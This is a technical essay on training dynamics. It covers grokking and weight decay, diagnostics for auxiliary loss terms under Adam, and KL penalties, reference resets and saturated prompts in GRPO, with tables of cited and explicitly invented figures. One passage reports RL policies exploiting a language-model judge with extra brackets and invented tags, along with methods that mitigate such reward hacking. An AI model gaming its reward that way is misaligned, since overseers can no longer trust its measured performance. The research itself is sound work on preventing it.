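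The effect of changing the learning rate was much less predictable. At λ = 1, cutting the rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 should have lengthened the wait tenfold, but the wait grew from 1,760 steps to about 100,000, a factor of 57.

Truong and colleagues also find that the delay is longer when the weights have to shrink further. It grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the squared norm at fitting and the squared norm after generalization. At λ = 1, the squared norm fell by about 0.14% per step. They compare this with ηλ, which is 0.1%, and conclude that AdamW speeds up the decay. But shrinking the parameters by 0.1% shrinks their squares by 0.2%, so the norm fell more slowly than it would have under weight decay alone. This agrees with the slow shrinkage the group measured in its first-passage work.

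### Whether weight decay is necessary

Grokking also happens without weight decay, at least in classification. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* cites several cases, along with a result by Lyu and colleagues that the transition comes much later and less sharply without weight decay. The gradient of cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, and Soudry and colleagues showed that in linear classifiers the remaining gradient favours wide margins. Boursier and his co-authors know of no example of grokking without weight decay in regression. That makes sense, since a squared loss has no gradient once the fit is exact, though a model with a little training error remaining could still improve.

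More recent work supports the view that weight decay is optional. The model studied by *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) can generalize late without it, though regularization changes the length of the delay and can prevent the model from reaching a given level of test performance. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes a network that generalized without weight decay, then lost that ability late in training while its weights kept growing. An otherwise identical run with a weight decay of 0.01 kept its test accuracy. For someone deciding how long to train, weight decay's effect on keeping test accuracy may matter more than its effect on the delay.

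The λ = 2 runs in the table above are evidence that smaller weights are not what improves the predictions, because a small norm was not enough. Those networks fitted their training data with a squared norm of about 600, already below the 970 or so at which the networks with λ = 0.3 had generalized, and most of them never generalized.

*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) credits the effective learning rate instead, which is the step size relative to the size of the parameters. Weight decay raises it by shrinking the parameters. Networks generalized quickly and consistently when the experimenters held the parameter norm fixed, but otherwise did so only under strong weight decay. The learning rate also had a larger effect than the decay coefficient, which fits the 57-fold slowdown Truong and colleagues saw.

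The choice of penalty matters as well. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) replaced weight decay with a penalty on the sum of the parameters' absolute values, and in another run with one on the singular values of the weight matrices. Both produced grokking on modular addition, and smaller coefficients again meant longer delays. With the absolute-value penalty, the ordinary norm rose while the network was learning to generalize. Weight decay is thus one of many penalties that can select among solutions the main loss treats as equal. (A KL penalty makes a similar choice among policies that all earn full reward, favouring those close to the reference policy.)

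### Weight decay in large models

Almost all the evidence so far comes from small networks trained for many passes over the same data. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D’Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) argue that weight decay works in larger models by changing the training dynamics, and that its direct effect as a penalty hardly matters. They write in the abstract that it is never useful as an explicit regularizer, but use "seldom" in the conclusion.

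Their best evidence against the norm-based account comes from ResNet image classifiers. They trained several with the same λ but different initial learning rates, then lowered all the learning rates to the same small value. The models ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and therefore the same penalized loss, but their test errors differed, so the penalized loss can't explain the difference.

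They propose that weight decay helps by stopping the weights from growing, which keeps cross-entropy from falling toward zero, so the gradients of individual batches stay large and noisy. They conjecture that this noise steers training toward networks whose outputs are less sensitive to small changes in the parameters. The measured sensitivity did fall as ηλ rose, and test error on Tiny ImageNet was lowest when ηλ was about 0.005. If they are right, weight decay improves these models by keeping the main loss out of the flat region where the two-phase theorem applies.

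In the language-model experiments, a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained for 50,000 steps, mostly on text it had not seen before. Training and test loss were nearly equal even without weight decay, so the model was not overfitting, but weight decay still lowered the final training loss. A second model, trained without weight decay but with a learning-rate schedule that reproduced the same effective learning rate, η/‖w‖, matched the whole loss curve. This worked only in 32-bit arithmetic, and the same approach diverged in bf16. In a separate bf16 test with longer contexts and a higher learning rate, every run without weight decay diverged, while those with it stayed stable. Switching weight decay off partway through a run should therefore change the effective step size and may affect stability.

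With λ = 0.1, ηλ added up to about 1.65 over that run, so weight decay had plenty of time to act. But the main loss was still falling, so there was no flat set of solutions for weight decay to move the weights along. After 1/(ηλ) steps, weight decay has had time to reshape the weights, but the step count doesn't determine whether the result is a grokking-style drift.

Both sides agree that weight decay keeps changing a model long after training accuracy has levelled off, and the timescale is 1/(ηλ) both for normalized networks and for the drift in the theorem. They disagree about why test performance improves. Slow norm reduction convincingly explains the improvement in regression problems like matrix completion, where the smaller solution is also the simpler one. For image classifiers, the ResNet comparison is strong evidence against that explanation. For language-model pretraining, the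 learning-rate explanation fits best, but D'Angelo and colleagues tested it on a small model and acknowledge that they ran no truly large-scale experiments.

The learning rate also enters Defazio's derivation of the late rise in gradient norms. If a normalization layer follows a weight matrix x, the gradient g is always perpendicular to x, because rescaling x changes nothing. By Pythagoras, every gradient step then lengthens x slightly, and weight decay shortens it again. Under plain stochastic gradient descent the two effects balance when

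$$\frac{\lVert g \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert} = \sqrt{\frac{2\lambda}{\eta}}$$

As the learning rate falls toward the end of a run, the right-hand side, which is the target ratio, rises. A tenfold cut raises the target about 3.2-fold, although the actual ratio lags behind because a low learning rate also slows the adjustment. Defazio keeps the target constant by multiplying λ by the current learning rate divided by its maximum. In his 200-billion-token language-model run, this fix removed most of the late rise in gradient norm and gave a lower loss. A growing gradient norm at the end of pretraining can therefore be a side effect of the learning-rate schedule, with no change in how well the model satisfies the main objective.

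The same formula shows that weight decay can control the norm of the weights even when it is much smaller than the gradient. In one of his ImageNet runs, with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, the weight decay term at the balance point is about 0.2% of the size of the gradient. This is enough to hold the norm steady because the gradient is perpendicular to the weights and lengthens them by only about 0.001% per step.

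## Measuring which term drives the updates

Training programs usually log the total loss and the total gradient norm, which don't separate the main objective from the auxiliary term. Separating them takes four steps, roughly in order of effort: logging each term separately, computing each term's gradient on a fixed batch, comparing the gradients' sizes and directions, and rerunning the end of training without the auxiliary term.

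### Logs and probe gradients

Logging M and λA separately takes almost no extra compute, because the program calculates both anyway. It prevents the common mistake of reading a falling total as progress on the main objective. In the three-weight model that drifts toward (1, 1, 1), the total loss falls from 0.082 at step 20 to 0.015 at step 5,000, and the penalty accounts for all but about 0.00003 of the drop. With GRPO, it is useful to log the main reward itself and the share of zero-variance groups (prompts whose answers all earned the same main reward). That share gives an early warning about small reward terms.

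A flat curve doesn't prove that the main gradient has faded. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a GRPO run whose error levelled off at 12.7% while its gradient norm stayed well above zero. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) reports a GRPO run whose gradient norm was exactly zero on 43 of its last 45 updates, after its reward had got worse. An exact zero almost certainly means that no auxiliary loss term was contributing to the gradient either, so any further change in the parameters must have come from Adam's momentum or decoupled weight decay.

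The second step is to pause training at regular intervals, run the model on a fixed probe batch, and do one backward pass per term. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?*, did this every 50 steps with the same 64 examples, in small transformers that learned both to draw coloured grids from descriptions and to answer questions about them. A backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so with two terms and a probe batch as big as a training batch, probing every 50 steps adds about 3% to the training time. A squared-parameter penalty needs no backward pass, since its gradient is a multiple of the parameters.

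Each full gradient takes as much memory as the model. *Neptuna* (2026), a framework for training models of fluid flow, stores only summary statistics of each term's gradient. To measure which term drives the updates, it's enough to store each gradient's squared length and the gradients' dot product for each layer.

In reinforcement learning, the probe should be a fixed set of prompts with fresh answers from the current policy. If the auxiliary term is part of the reward, the advantage splits into a main part and an auxiliary part. Each part equals its reward component minus that component's group mean, divided by the standard deviation of the total reward.

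The third step is to compute the gradient share and the cosine between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. The two numbers are much more useful together. When the share is one half, a cosine near −1 means the gradients nearly cancel and the model barely changes, while a cosine near zero means the auxiliary term is still moving the model. Du and colleagues also use the cosine to decide when to apply the auxiliary loss.

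Several things can spoil these readings.

Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, compared gradients in image models. On street scenes, the cosines between two tasks' gradients varied no more than those between one task's gradients on different images. Gradient sizes differed more consistently between tasks, so I would trust a single measurement of a term's share of the gradient more than a single cosine.

 

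The random error in a gradient averaged over a probe set shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, so halving the error takes four times as many examples.

Noise also makes the main gradient look longer than it is. Splitting the probe batch into two random halves and taking the dot product of their main gradients corrects for this. The errors in the two halves are independent, so on average the dot product equals the squared length of the true gradient.

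The main and auxiliary gradients should be computed on the same examples, because the cosine between them can be misleading otherwise. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) compared tasks that predict properties of molecules. When the tasks shared fewer than 30% of their molecules, the cosines between their gradients no longer reflected how the tasks were related.

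If the probe batch is easier for the model than typical training data, the main objective looks saturated long before it is. Drawing the probe batch at random from the training distribution and occasionally checking it against a fresh batch avoids this.

A norm over the whole model can mostly reflect a single layer. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) points out that a load-balancing loss sends a gradient to every parameter, although the balance in each layer depends mainly on that layer's router. The loss could therefore dominate the routers' updates while contributing little to the whole-model norm.

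### Why raw norms mislead under Adam

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter: m, of the gradient, and v, of its square. With learning rate η, the step that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, define is

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\varepsilon}$$

where the hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero. Suppose the main gradient has vanished and only a steady auxiliary gradient λa remains. Then $\hat m$ settles at λa and $\hat v$ at λ²a², so

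$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{\lambda a}{\lambda |a| + \varepsilon} \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(a)$$

as long as λ|a| is much larger than ε, which is usually 10⁻⁸. The coefficient has cancelled. The parameter moves by almost the full learning rate at each step whether λ is 0.1 or 0.0001, while the raw gradient norm may be so small that training seems to have stopped.

Elich and colleagues prove that when a multi-task network is trained with Adam, a constant loss weight has no effect on output layers used by only one task. It still affects the shared layers, where the tasks' gradients combine before Adam normalizes them. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) finds that Adam cancels a factor common to the whole loss but doesn't change which data source dominates the mixture. So λ affects a parameter's updates while both terms act on it, but has little effect once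 only the auxiliary term does.

In practice, minibatch noise from the main loss often keeps the step well below η. A main gradient that averages zero still varies between batches, and its squares don't cancel. If its standard deviation is σ, the average step has size

$$\eta\,\frac{\lambda |a|}{\sqrt{\lambda^2a^2+\sigma^2}}$$

When σ is 100 times λ|a|, the auxiliary term moves the parameter by an average of 1% of η per step, which is again proportional to λ. This movement can still exceed the effect of noise over a long run, because independent noise moves the parameter by about η√N over N steps, while the auxiliary term moves it by 0.01ηN, which is larger after 10,000 steps.

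The denominator also lags behind the gradient. With the usual decay rate of 0.999, v averages over roughly the last 1,000 steps. If the main gradient suddenly vanishes, its old contribution to √v takes about 4,600 steps to shrink tenfold. If the main gradient had been 1,000 times the size of the auxiliary gradient, the auxiliary step would approach η only after about 14,000 steps. With a decay rate of 0.95, which is common for language models, this would take about 270 steps.

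Dividing both gradients by √D, parameter by parameter, makes the probe readings reflect what Adam does. Here $D = \sqrt{\hat v}+\varepsilon$ is the denominator of Adam's update, which can be read from the optimizer. In these rescaled coordinates, Adam's step is plain gradient descent apart from momentum, so shares and cosines have their usual meaning again.

The correction can turn perpendicular gradients into nearly opposite ones. For example, a main gradient of (1, 1) and an auxiliary gradient of (−1, 1) have a raw cosine of zero. If D is 1 for the first parameter and 100 for the second, the rescaled gradients are (1, 0.1) and (−1, 0.1), with a cosine of −0.98, so the auxiliary step raises the main loss. *Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models* (Gikalo, Reimers and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a training method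 that makes the auxiliary step perpendicular to the main gradient after Adam's division. The method requires one extra backward pass per step.

In *AdaTask*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2022) measure each task's share of the update separately for each parameter. A task's share is the running average of the squared updates it causes, divided by the sum of these averages over all tasks. In a test with two regression tasks, they added noise to the 1% of shared parameters that task B dominated most. At the highest noise level, B's error rose by 175% and A's by only 3%, so the measure identifies parameters that matter to one task. By this measure, a method that equalizes the tasks' overall gradient norms left about 90% of the parameters balanced in the first layer, but only 40% in the fourth.

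### Added penalties and decoupled decay

Adam's rescaling applies to every term in the loss, including a squared-parameter penalty. With η = 0.001, such a penalty acting alone shrinks a parameter of size 0.05 to about 37% of its size in roughly 50 steps, almost regardless of λ. Decoupled weight decay, as in AdamW, takes 1/(ηλ) steps to shrink it by the same factor, or 100,000 at λ = 0.01.

Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) introduced AdamW in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* and proved that no coefficient on an added penalty can reproduce decoupled decay when the optimizer scales parameters differently. Decoupled decay shrinks all parameters at the same rate, but an added penalty has less effect on parameters with a history of large gradients. Common libraries multiply the decay coefficient λ by the base learning rate, and the paper's algorithm doesn't, so at a learning rate of 0.001 the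 same λ produces a thousand times as much decay in the paper's version.

Bjorck, Weinberger and Gomes (2020), in *Understanding Decoupled and Early Weight Decay*, compared weight decay added to the loss as a penalty with decoupled decay in agents that learned Atari games. With λ = 0.001, the average score on Breakout was 1 with the added penalty, 77 with decoupled decay and 52 with neither. When they kept the penalty in Adam but gave it separate running averages, the score was 62. They conclude that the damage comes from mixing the two gradients in shared averages, where the penalty can "drown out" the main objective, and not from Adam's division itself. With λ = 10⁻⁶, the score with the added penalty was 89, so a small enough coefficient also avoided the problem.

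Decoupled weight decay can be measured by the ratio of its step length, ηλ‖θ‖, to the length of Adam's step. Computing this ratio needs no backward pass. But decay can still have an important effect when the ratio is small, as Defazio's ImageNet run showed. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that his correction for the late rise in gradient norms was effective on large models.

### Branching from a late checkpoint

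Gradient readings can't establish that a term matters to the finished model. In 63 training runs, Jiang and colleagues found that cosines between the two gradients, measured a quarter of the way through, barely predicted the final score. Removing all conflict between the gradients changed the score by 0.002, compared with a spread of 0.037 between random seeds. One optimizer variant never learned to draw the grids, yet its average cosine was 0.002, almost the same as the 0.001 of ordinary training. The ratio of gradient norms did reveal that failure, but it predicted nothing among the runs that had learned to draw. These were tiny models trained on synthetic data, so the result may not carry over to large ones, but it is a good reason to check gradient readings with an experiment.

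The fourth step is to save a late checkpoint with the parameters, Adam's running averages and the position in the data, then continue training from it twice, once unchanged and once with λ = 0. The original run can serve as the unchanged branch, so the test requires only one extra branch, plus two or three repeats of each to measure ordinary variation. Halving λ is a much weaker test. Where only the auxiliary term remains, Adam cancels the change, so the two branches look alike even though that term drives all the updates.

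The branches must also run long enough. For decoupled decay, that means a sizeable fraction of 1/(ηλ) steps.

Comparing the branches only on the main loss can miss what the auxiliary term changes. Gikalo and colleagues trained groups of ten models to predict how much water evaporates from land, and used an auxiliary term to push apart the models' estimates of how much of that water passes through plants. The range of estimates for the plants' share within a group grew from 0.03 to 0.49, yet every model trained with the term still fitted the test data better than the worst model trained without it.

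A branch only shows what the term does from the checkpoint onward. Bjorck and colleagues replicated an earlier finding that an image classifier does as well when weight decay stops after epoch 50 as when it continues to the end, but benefits little when weight decay starts at epoch 50. A branch without weight decay from epoch 50 would therefore suggest that weight decay does nothing, even though it had kept the weights small until then. Removing a term from the loss also removes its contribution to Adam's denominator, so noise in the main gradient may cause larger steps.

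### Interpreting a set of readings

The numbers below are invented. They describe a classifier trained with Adam on a loss that includes a fixed-weight penalty on its internal activations. The last four rows use gradients divided by √D, and the ranges show the spread over four probe batches.

| Invented reading | Early (step 500) | Middle (step 10,000) | Late (step 40,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main loss | 1.400 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
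| λA | 0.050 | 0.062 | 0.015 |
| Total loss | 1.450 | 0.082 | 0.036 |
| Raw gradient share of λA | 1% | 12% | 35% |
| Length of main gradient | 40 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Length of λA's gradient | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Gradient share of λA | 2% | 25% | 60% |
| Cosine | 0.01 ± 0.03 | −0.05 ± 0.06 | −0.65 ± 0.08 |

The penalty has little effect early in training. By step 10,000 the main loss has levelled off, but its gradient is still three times as large as the penalty's, and the cosine between the two gradients is indistinguishable from zero. It is too early to say that the penalty has taken over.

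Between the middle and late readings, the total loss falls by more than half while the main loss rises slightly, so all the improvement comes from the penalty. The penalty's rescaled gradient grows even though λA shrinks, because Adam's denominators have become smaller. Going by the raw share of 35% alone, one would think the main objective still dominated the updates.

Late in training, the cosine between the two gradients is −0.65, so the part of the penalty's gradient that opposes the main gradient has length 0.65 × 1.8 = 1.17. This nearly cancels the main gradient, which has length 1.2. The remaining gradient has length 1.4 and comes almost entirely from the penalty, so the model is drifting in directions that have little first-order effect on the main loss.

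Suppose that three pairs of branches then run for another 5,000 steps. The main loss stays at 0.021 with or without the penalty, but accuracy on unfamiliar inputs is 74% with it and 79% without it, and repeats differ by less than a point. The takeover is then harmful, and it is better to remove the penalty at step 40,000 than to keep it. If the accuracies had matched, the drift shown by the same gradient readings would have done no measurable harm over those 5,000 steps.

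## KL penalties: keep, weaken, move the reference or remove

Late in training, you can keep a KL penalty with its coefficient β unchanged, lower β, replace the reference policy with a more recent copy of the model, or remove the penalty. The right choice depends on what the penalty still does once most answers are correct.

### How the balance shifts in GRPO

Only the KL penalty supplies a gradient in a zero-variance group, by the lemma in *ExTra*. Such groups become common well before a model is perfect. If each answer to a prompt is independently correct with probability ρ, all G answers are correct with probability $\rho^G$.

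| Success rate ρ | All correct, 8 samples | All correct, 16 samples | All correct, 32 samples | Average size of advantage, 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.97 |
| 90% | 43% | 19% | 3% | 0.51 |
| 98% | 85% | 72% | 52% | 0.14 |
| 99% | 92% | 85% | 72% | 0.07 |

The last column counts zero-variance groups as zero. Between 50% and 99% success, the average advantage shrinks about thirteenfold.

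These figures assume that all prompts are equally hard. If the model instead always solves half of them and solves the other half 80% of the time, average success is still 90%. But with 16 samples per prompt, 51% of the groups are all correct, compared with 19% in the table. Logging the share of all-correct groups directly is therefore safer than inferring it from accuracy.

The reward gradient fades under other policy-gradient methods too. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier result that the reward gradient on a prompt vanishes as the variance of the reward over the model's own answers goes to zero. For pass/fail rewards this variance is ρ(1 − ρ), which falls from 0.25 at 50% success to about 0.01 at 99%. But the variance can also be low because a reward model gives nearly the same score to every answer the policy is likely to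 write, even if it ranks them perfectly. A stalled reward may then come from a weak signal, which lowering β would do little to fix.

While the main objective's gradient weakens, the KL penalty pulls harder as the policy moves away from its reference. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained without a penalty and found that the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

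### Where the penalty pulls

For pass/fail rewards, the divergence on a prompt splits into three parts:

$$\mathrm{KL} = K_{\text{success}} + \rho\,K_{\text{correct}} + (1-\rho)\,K_{\text{wrong}}$$

$K_{\text{success}}$ compares the success rates of the policy and its reference. $K_{\text{correct}}$ compares how the two models divide their probability among correct answers, and $K_{\text{wrong}}$ does the same for wrong ones.

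Start with the success rate. Let z be its log-odds, ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)), and let z₀ be the reference policy's log-odds. The expected reward has slope ρ(1 − ρ) with respect to z, and the penalty has slope βρ(1 − ρ)(z − z₀). Their ratio is

$$r = \beta\,(z - z_0)$$

The slopes of the penalty and the reward shrink together as success approaches 100%, so the ratio of the penalty's slope to the reward's grows only with the change in log-odds. If success has risen from 50% to 99%, that change is 4.6, and with β = 0.04 the ratio is 0.18. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which strengthens the reward signal at high success rates and lowers the ratio to about 0.05 with groups of 16. A penalty this small can do little to pull the success rate back down.

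Among correct answers, though, the reward does not counteract the penalty. They all earn the same reward, so shifting probability between them doesn't change the expected reward, and the factor ρ in front of $K_{\text{correct}}$ is close to one, so the penalty applies at nearly full weight. Suppose the reference policy splits its correct answers 60/40 between algebraic and geometric solutions, and training has drifted to 95/5 by chance. The penalty pulls the split back toward 60/40, which restores variety. But if the algebraic solutions are clearer in a way the checker can't detect, the penalty also undoes an improvement.

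Prompts also share the model's parameters, so the KL penalty's pull on solved prompts can affect unsolved ones. In a batch of 256 prompts, each with a 98% success rate and 16 samples, about 71 groups produce a reward gradient, while all 256 can produce a KL gradient.

### The policy that the penalty selects

For a given β, the policy with the best balance of reward and KL penalty has a closed form:

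$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability of answer y under the reference policy, and R(y) is the answer's reward. With pass/fail rewards, this multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, enough to raise a 1% success rate to 99.6%.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, inverts the formula to find the β that corresponds to a target success rate:

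$$\frac{1}{\beta} = \ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} - \ln\frac{\rho_0}{1-\rho_0}$$

where ρ₀ is the reference policy's success rate. For a target of 90%, β is 0.23 if the reference succeeds 10% of the time and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. A β copied from another project can therefore be much stricter or looser than intended. (With GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the optimum lies at a higher success rate than this formula gives.)

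Many different policies earn full reward, and without a KL penalty the training objective scores them equally, whether they always write the same correct answer or write a hundred different ones. Dymetman shows that as β goes to zero, the optimum approaches the reference policy with its wrong answers removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up in proportion, so the 60/40 split in the example above would remain.

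The divergence between this filtered policy and the reference is −ln ρ₀, the smallest divergence at which perfect accuracy is possible. It is 2.3 for a reference success rate of 10% and 0.7 for 50%. If a finished run's measured divergence, summed over the tokens of an answer, is 40 when the minimum is 2.3, most of the policy's movement away from the reference was not strictly necessary for correctness.

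In practice, a small β may not lead to the filtered policy, because a network may be unable to represent it. Dymetman illustrates this with three-token sequences that count as correct if the first and last tokens match. The model chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it cannot check the match directly. Nine sequences are correct. At β = 0.2 the trained model put 97% of its probability on three of them, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on just one.

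Other settings of the same small model came much closer to the filtered policy, but one of these succeeded only 39% of the time, so in this example there was a tradeoff between variety and correctness. Dymetman offers the collapse as a qualitative prediction for large models but does not prove that it must happen. The prediction is still a reason to check the variety of answers after lowering β, even if accuracy has gone up.

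### Moving the reference

A reference reset replaces the frozen reference policy with a recent copy of the model being trained. The KL gradient drops to zero at the reset and grows again as the policy moves away from the new reference.

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes about 16,000 GPU-hours of GRPO training on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, in eight consecutive runs with a KL coefficient of β = 0.0001. The researchers observed that the KL term "may increasingly dominate the loss" and shrink the policy updates. When validation scores fell or levelled off, they sometimes reset the reference policy and cleared the optimizer's running averages at the same time.

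Their second run is the best evidence that this helped. The first run ended with unstable training and falling validation scores. After a reset, the second continued with the same settings, and the scores improved again. The later runs are harder to interpret because the researchers also added instruction-following data, penalized answers that failed to end properly, and changed the number of samples and the context length. Even the second run changed both the reference and the optimizer state, and the researchers describe no matching run without a reset.

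It is also doubtful that the KL penalty held the model back. With GRPO, a term's large share of the loss value is weak evidence that it contributes a large share of the gradient. The researchers had filtered out zero-variance groups, so every prompt they trained on had a reward gradient. With β = 0.0001, the ratio r for the success rate is only 0.001 even after the log-odds change by 10.

Such a small β could still matter because of how they estimated the divergence. For each sampled text, the estimate is u − ln u − 1, where u is the text's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current one. The slope of this estimate with respect to the text's log-probability is 1 − u. If the policy samples a text that is 10,000 times more likely under the reference, β times the slope is about one in size, comparable to the effect of an advantage of one. Such samples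 are rare, but a few could cause the KL spikes that the researchers took as a cue to reset. Logging the largest u in each batch would show whether this is happening.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) more directly compared resetting the reference with keeping it fixed. They used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and tuned β separately for each method. The numbers below are win rates against reference answers. A large reward model judged the summaries, and GPT-4.1 Nano judged the instruction-following answers.

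| Task | Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summarization | Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summarization | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Summarization | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% |

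Resets helped a great deal in three of the four summarization settings but hardly at all in the instruction runs. Those runs were short and stopped early, so the resets may have had little time to take effect.

The summarization result is surprising given the closed-form optimum. If each round of training reaches its optimum, k rounds with resets produce the same policy as a single run with the original reference and a coefficient of β/k. Ackermann and colleagues tested this once, on Pythia 1B, by keeping the original reference and using β/i in round i. This schedule did better than a constant β but did not match resets.

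They also compared a fixed β of 0.06 with resets at β = 0.3. When the two should have been roughly equivalent, the reward model used in training gave them similar scores, but the larger model used as the judge clearly preferred the policy trained with resets, so the benefit did not come only from a weaker penalty. They suggest that the policy settles into regions where the reward model is more accurate. Within each round, the gradient norm and the reward model's error fell only after the reward levelled off, so they reset every 200 steps instead of as soon as the reward stalled. The KL penalty was also active during that late phase, so its pull toward the reference may have contributed.

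The equivalence with β/k implies that each reset weakens the constraint keeping the policy near the original model, and after enough resets almost nothing limits the total drift. If the policy has already learned to exploit the reward, a reset makes the penalty keep it close to that behaviour. The new reference should therefore be a checkpoint that did well on an independent evaluation, which may not be the most recent one.

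### Removing the penalty or filtering the groups

Doubts about KL penalties predate reasoning models. In 2022, Gao and colleagues trained GPT-3-style models against a learned reward and treated a larger reward model's score as the true score. At a given divergence from the starting policy, the true score was the same whatever the penalty coefficient. The penalty only made the run settle sooner, so its effect was "akin to early stopping". They warned that this result could be very sensitive to hyperparameters. The later finding that resets beat every fixed β tested on Pythia 1B suggests that how a run limits its drift can matter.

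The newer argument for removing the KL penalty comes from long chain-of-thought training. *Scaling Up RL* summarizes the argument that models naturally move far from their starting point when they learn to reason at length, so a penalty on that distance hinders them. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that Yu and colleagues published in 2025, is one method associated with this argument.

DAPO also discards zero-variance groups, meaning prompts whose answers all succeed or all fail, and samples more prompts until the batch is full. If a KL penalty is in use, this removes its gradient on those prompts too, so the penalty no longer acts alone on any prompt in the batch. On the remaining prompts, it can still act alone in directions where the reward is flat.

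Filtering requires more prompts as the model improves. With 16 samples per prompt and equally hard prompts, filling one place in the batch takes an average of 1.2 prompts at 90% success, 3.6 at 98% and 6.7 at 99%. In *ExTra*'s experiments, DAPO averaged 3.05 batches of generated answers per training step. It used 392,000 prompt instances, compared with 128,000 for plain GRPO, yet solved a smaller share of problems in at least one of 16 attempts (63.6% against 66.4%). NVIDIA's team got better results from DAPO's changes, which also include a looser limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability. In their small-scale tests, the changes raised scores on the AIME 2024 maths competition by up to five points.

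Some runs fail without a penalty. Liao, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL models to answer questions about distances and positions in videos in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). Training easily collapsed with β = 0 but stayed stable with β = 0.0001. They suggest this may be specific to the task. NVIDIA's researchers argue that the case for removing the penalty applies mainly to base models with no fine-tuning. Their own starting model could already write coherent reasoning, so keeping the trained model close to it had more value.

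How easily the policy can exploit the reward seems to matter more. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They scored answers for the reward with either a rule-based check or a 1.5-billion-parameter language model as a judge. The numbers are accuracies on the test set.

| Training reward | Model | No penalty | KL penalty, β = 0.05 | Gradient regularization |
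|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule-based check | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the rule-based check, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points and made almost no difference to the larger model's. The larger model collapsed when it was trained with the judge and no penalty. Ackermann and colleagues observed policies exploiting the judge with extra brackets and invented tags. They didn't tune the penalty's weight, β, in these runs, so a smaller value might have avoided the eight-point loss.

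Gradient regularization, their own method, did best in all four cases. It penalizes the squared length of the reward gradient, which steers training toward regions where the reward changes slowly. Its effect disappears when the reward gradient does, so unlike a KL penalty it can't take over after saturation. It requires an extra forward and backward pass, which raised the time per policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds in their experiments on harder maths problems. This added little to the total time, because generating the answers took 7.4 seconds. They warn that it could also favour a flat region where the reward is wrong.

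### Recovering a signal from solved prompts

Several 2026 methods try to restore the reward gradient on solved prompts, which would otherwise contribute only a KL gradient or nothing at all.

Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Too Correct to Learn*, propose generating half of each group normally and the other half with more exploration. In the exploratory half, the model begins each answer normally, then picks each token uniformly at random from its few most likely candidates. Some of these answers fail, so the rewards vary again. If the normal half always succeeds and the exploratory half succeeds 90% of the time, the variance rises from zero to 0.0475. The researchers suggest that the contrast in style helps even when every answer is correct, but with pass/fail rewards the advantages would still be zero.

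After training on the MATH dataset, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 41.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 26.6% with plain GRPO. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 28.1%, compared with 22.8%.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Save Your Saturated Data*. They kept only problems that the starting model had solved in all eight attempts, then compared ways of getting a signal from them, averaging the scores over eight benchmarks.

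| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| Plain GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Higher sampling temperature | 29.7 | 38.1 |
| Half-exploratory groups (Liang and colleagues) | 30.9 | 36.8 |
| Three imaginary zero rewards per group | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Added score from a reward model | 29.6 | 40.2 |
| Correct answers with the final result replaced | 27.7 | 33.4 |
| Wrong answers written on request | 31.5 | 41.2 |

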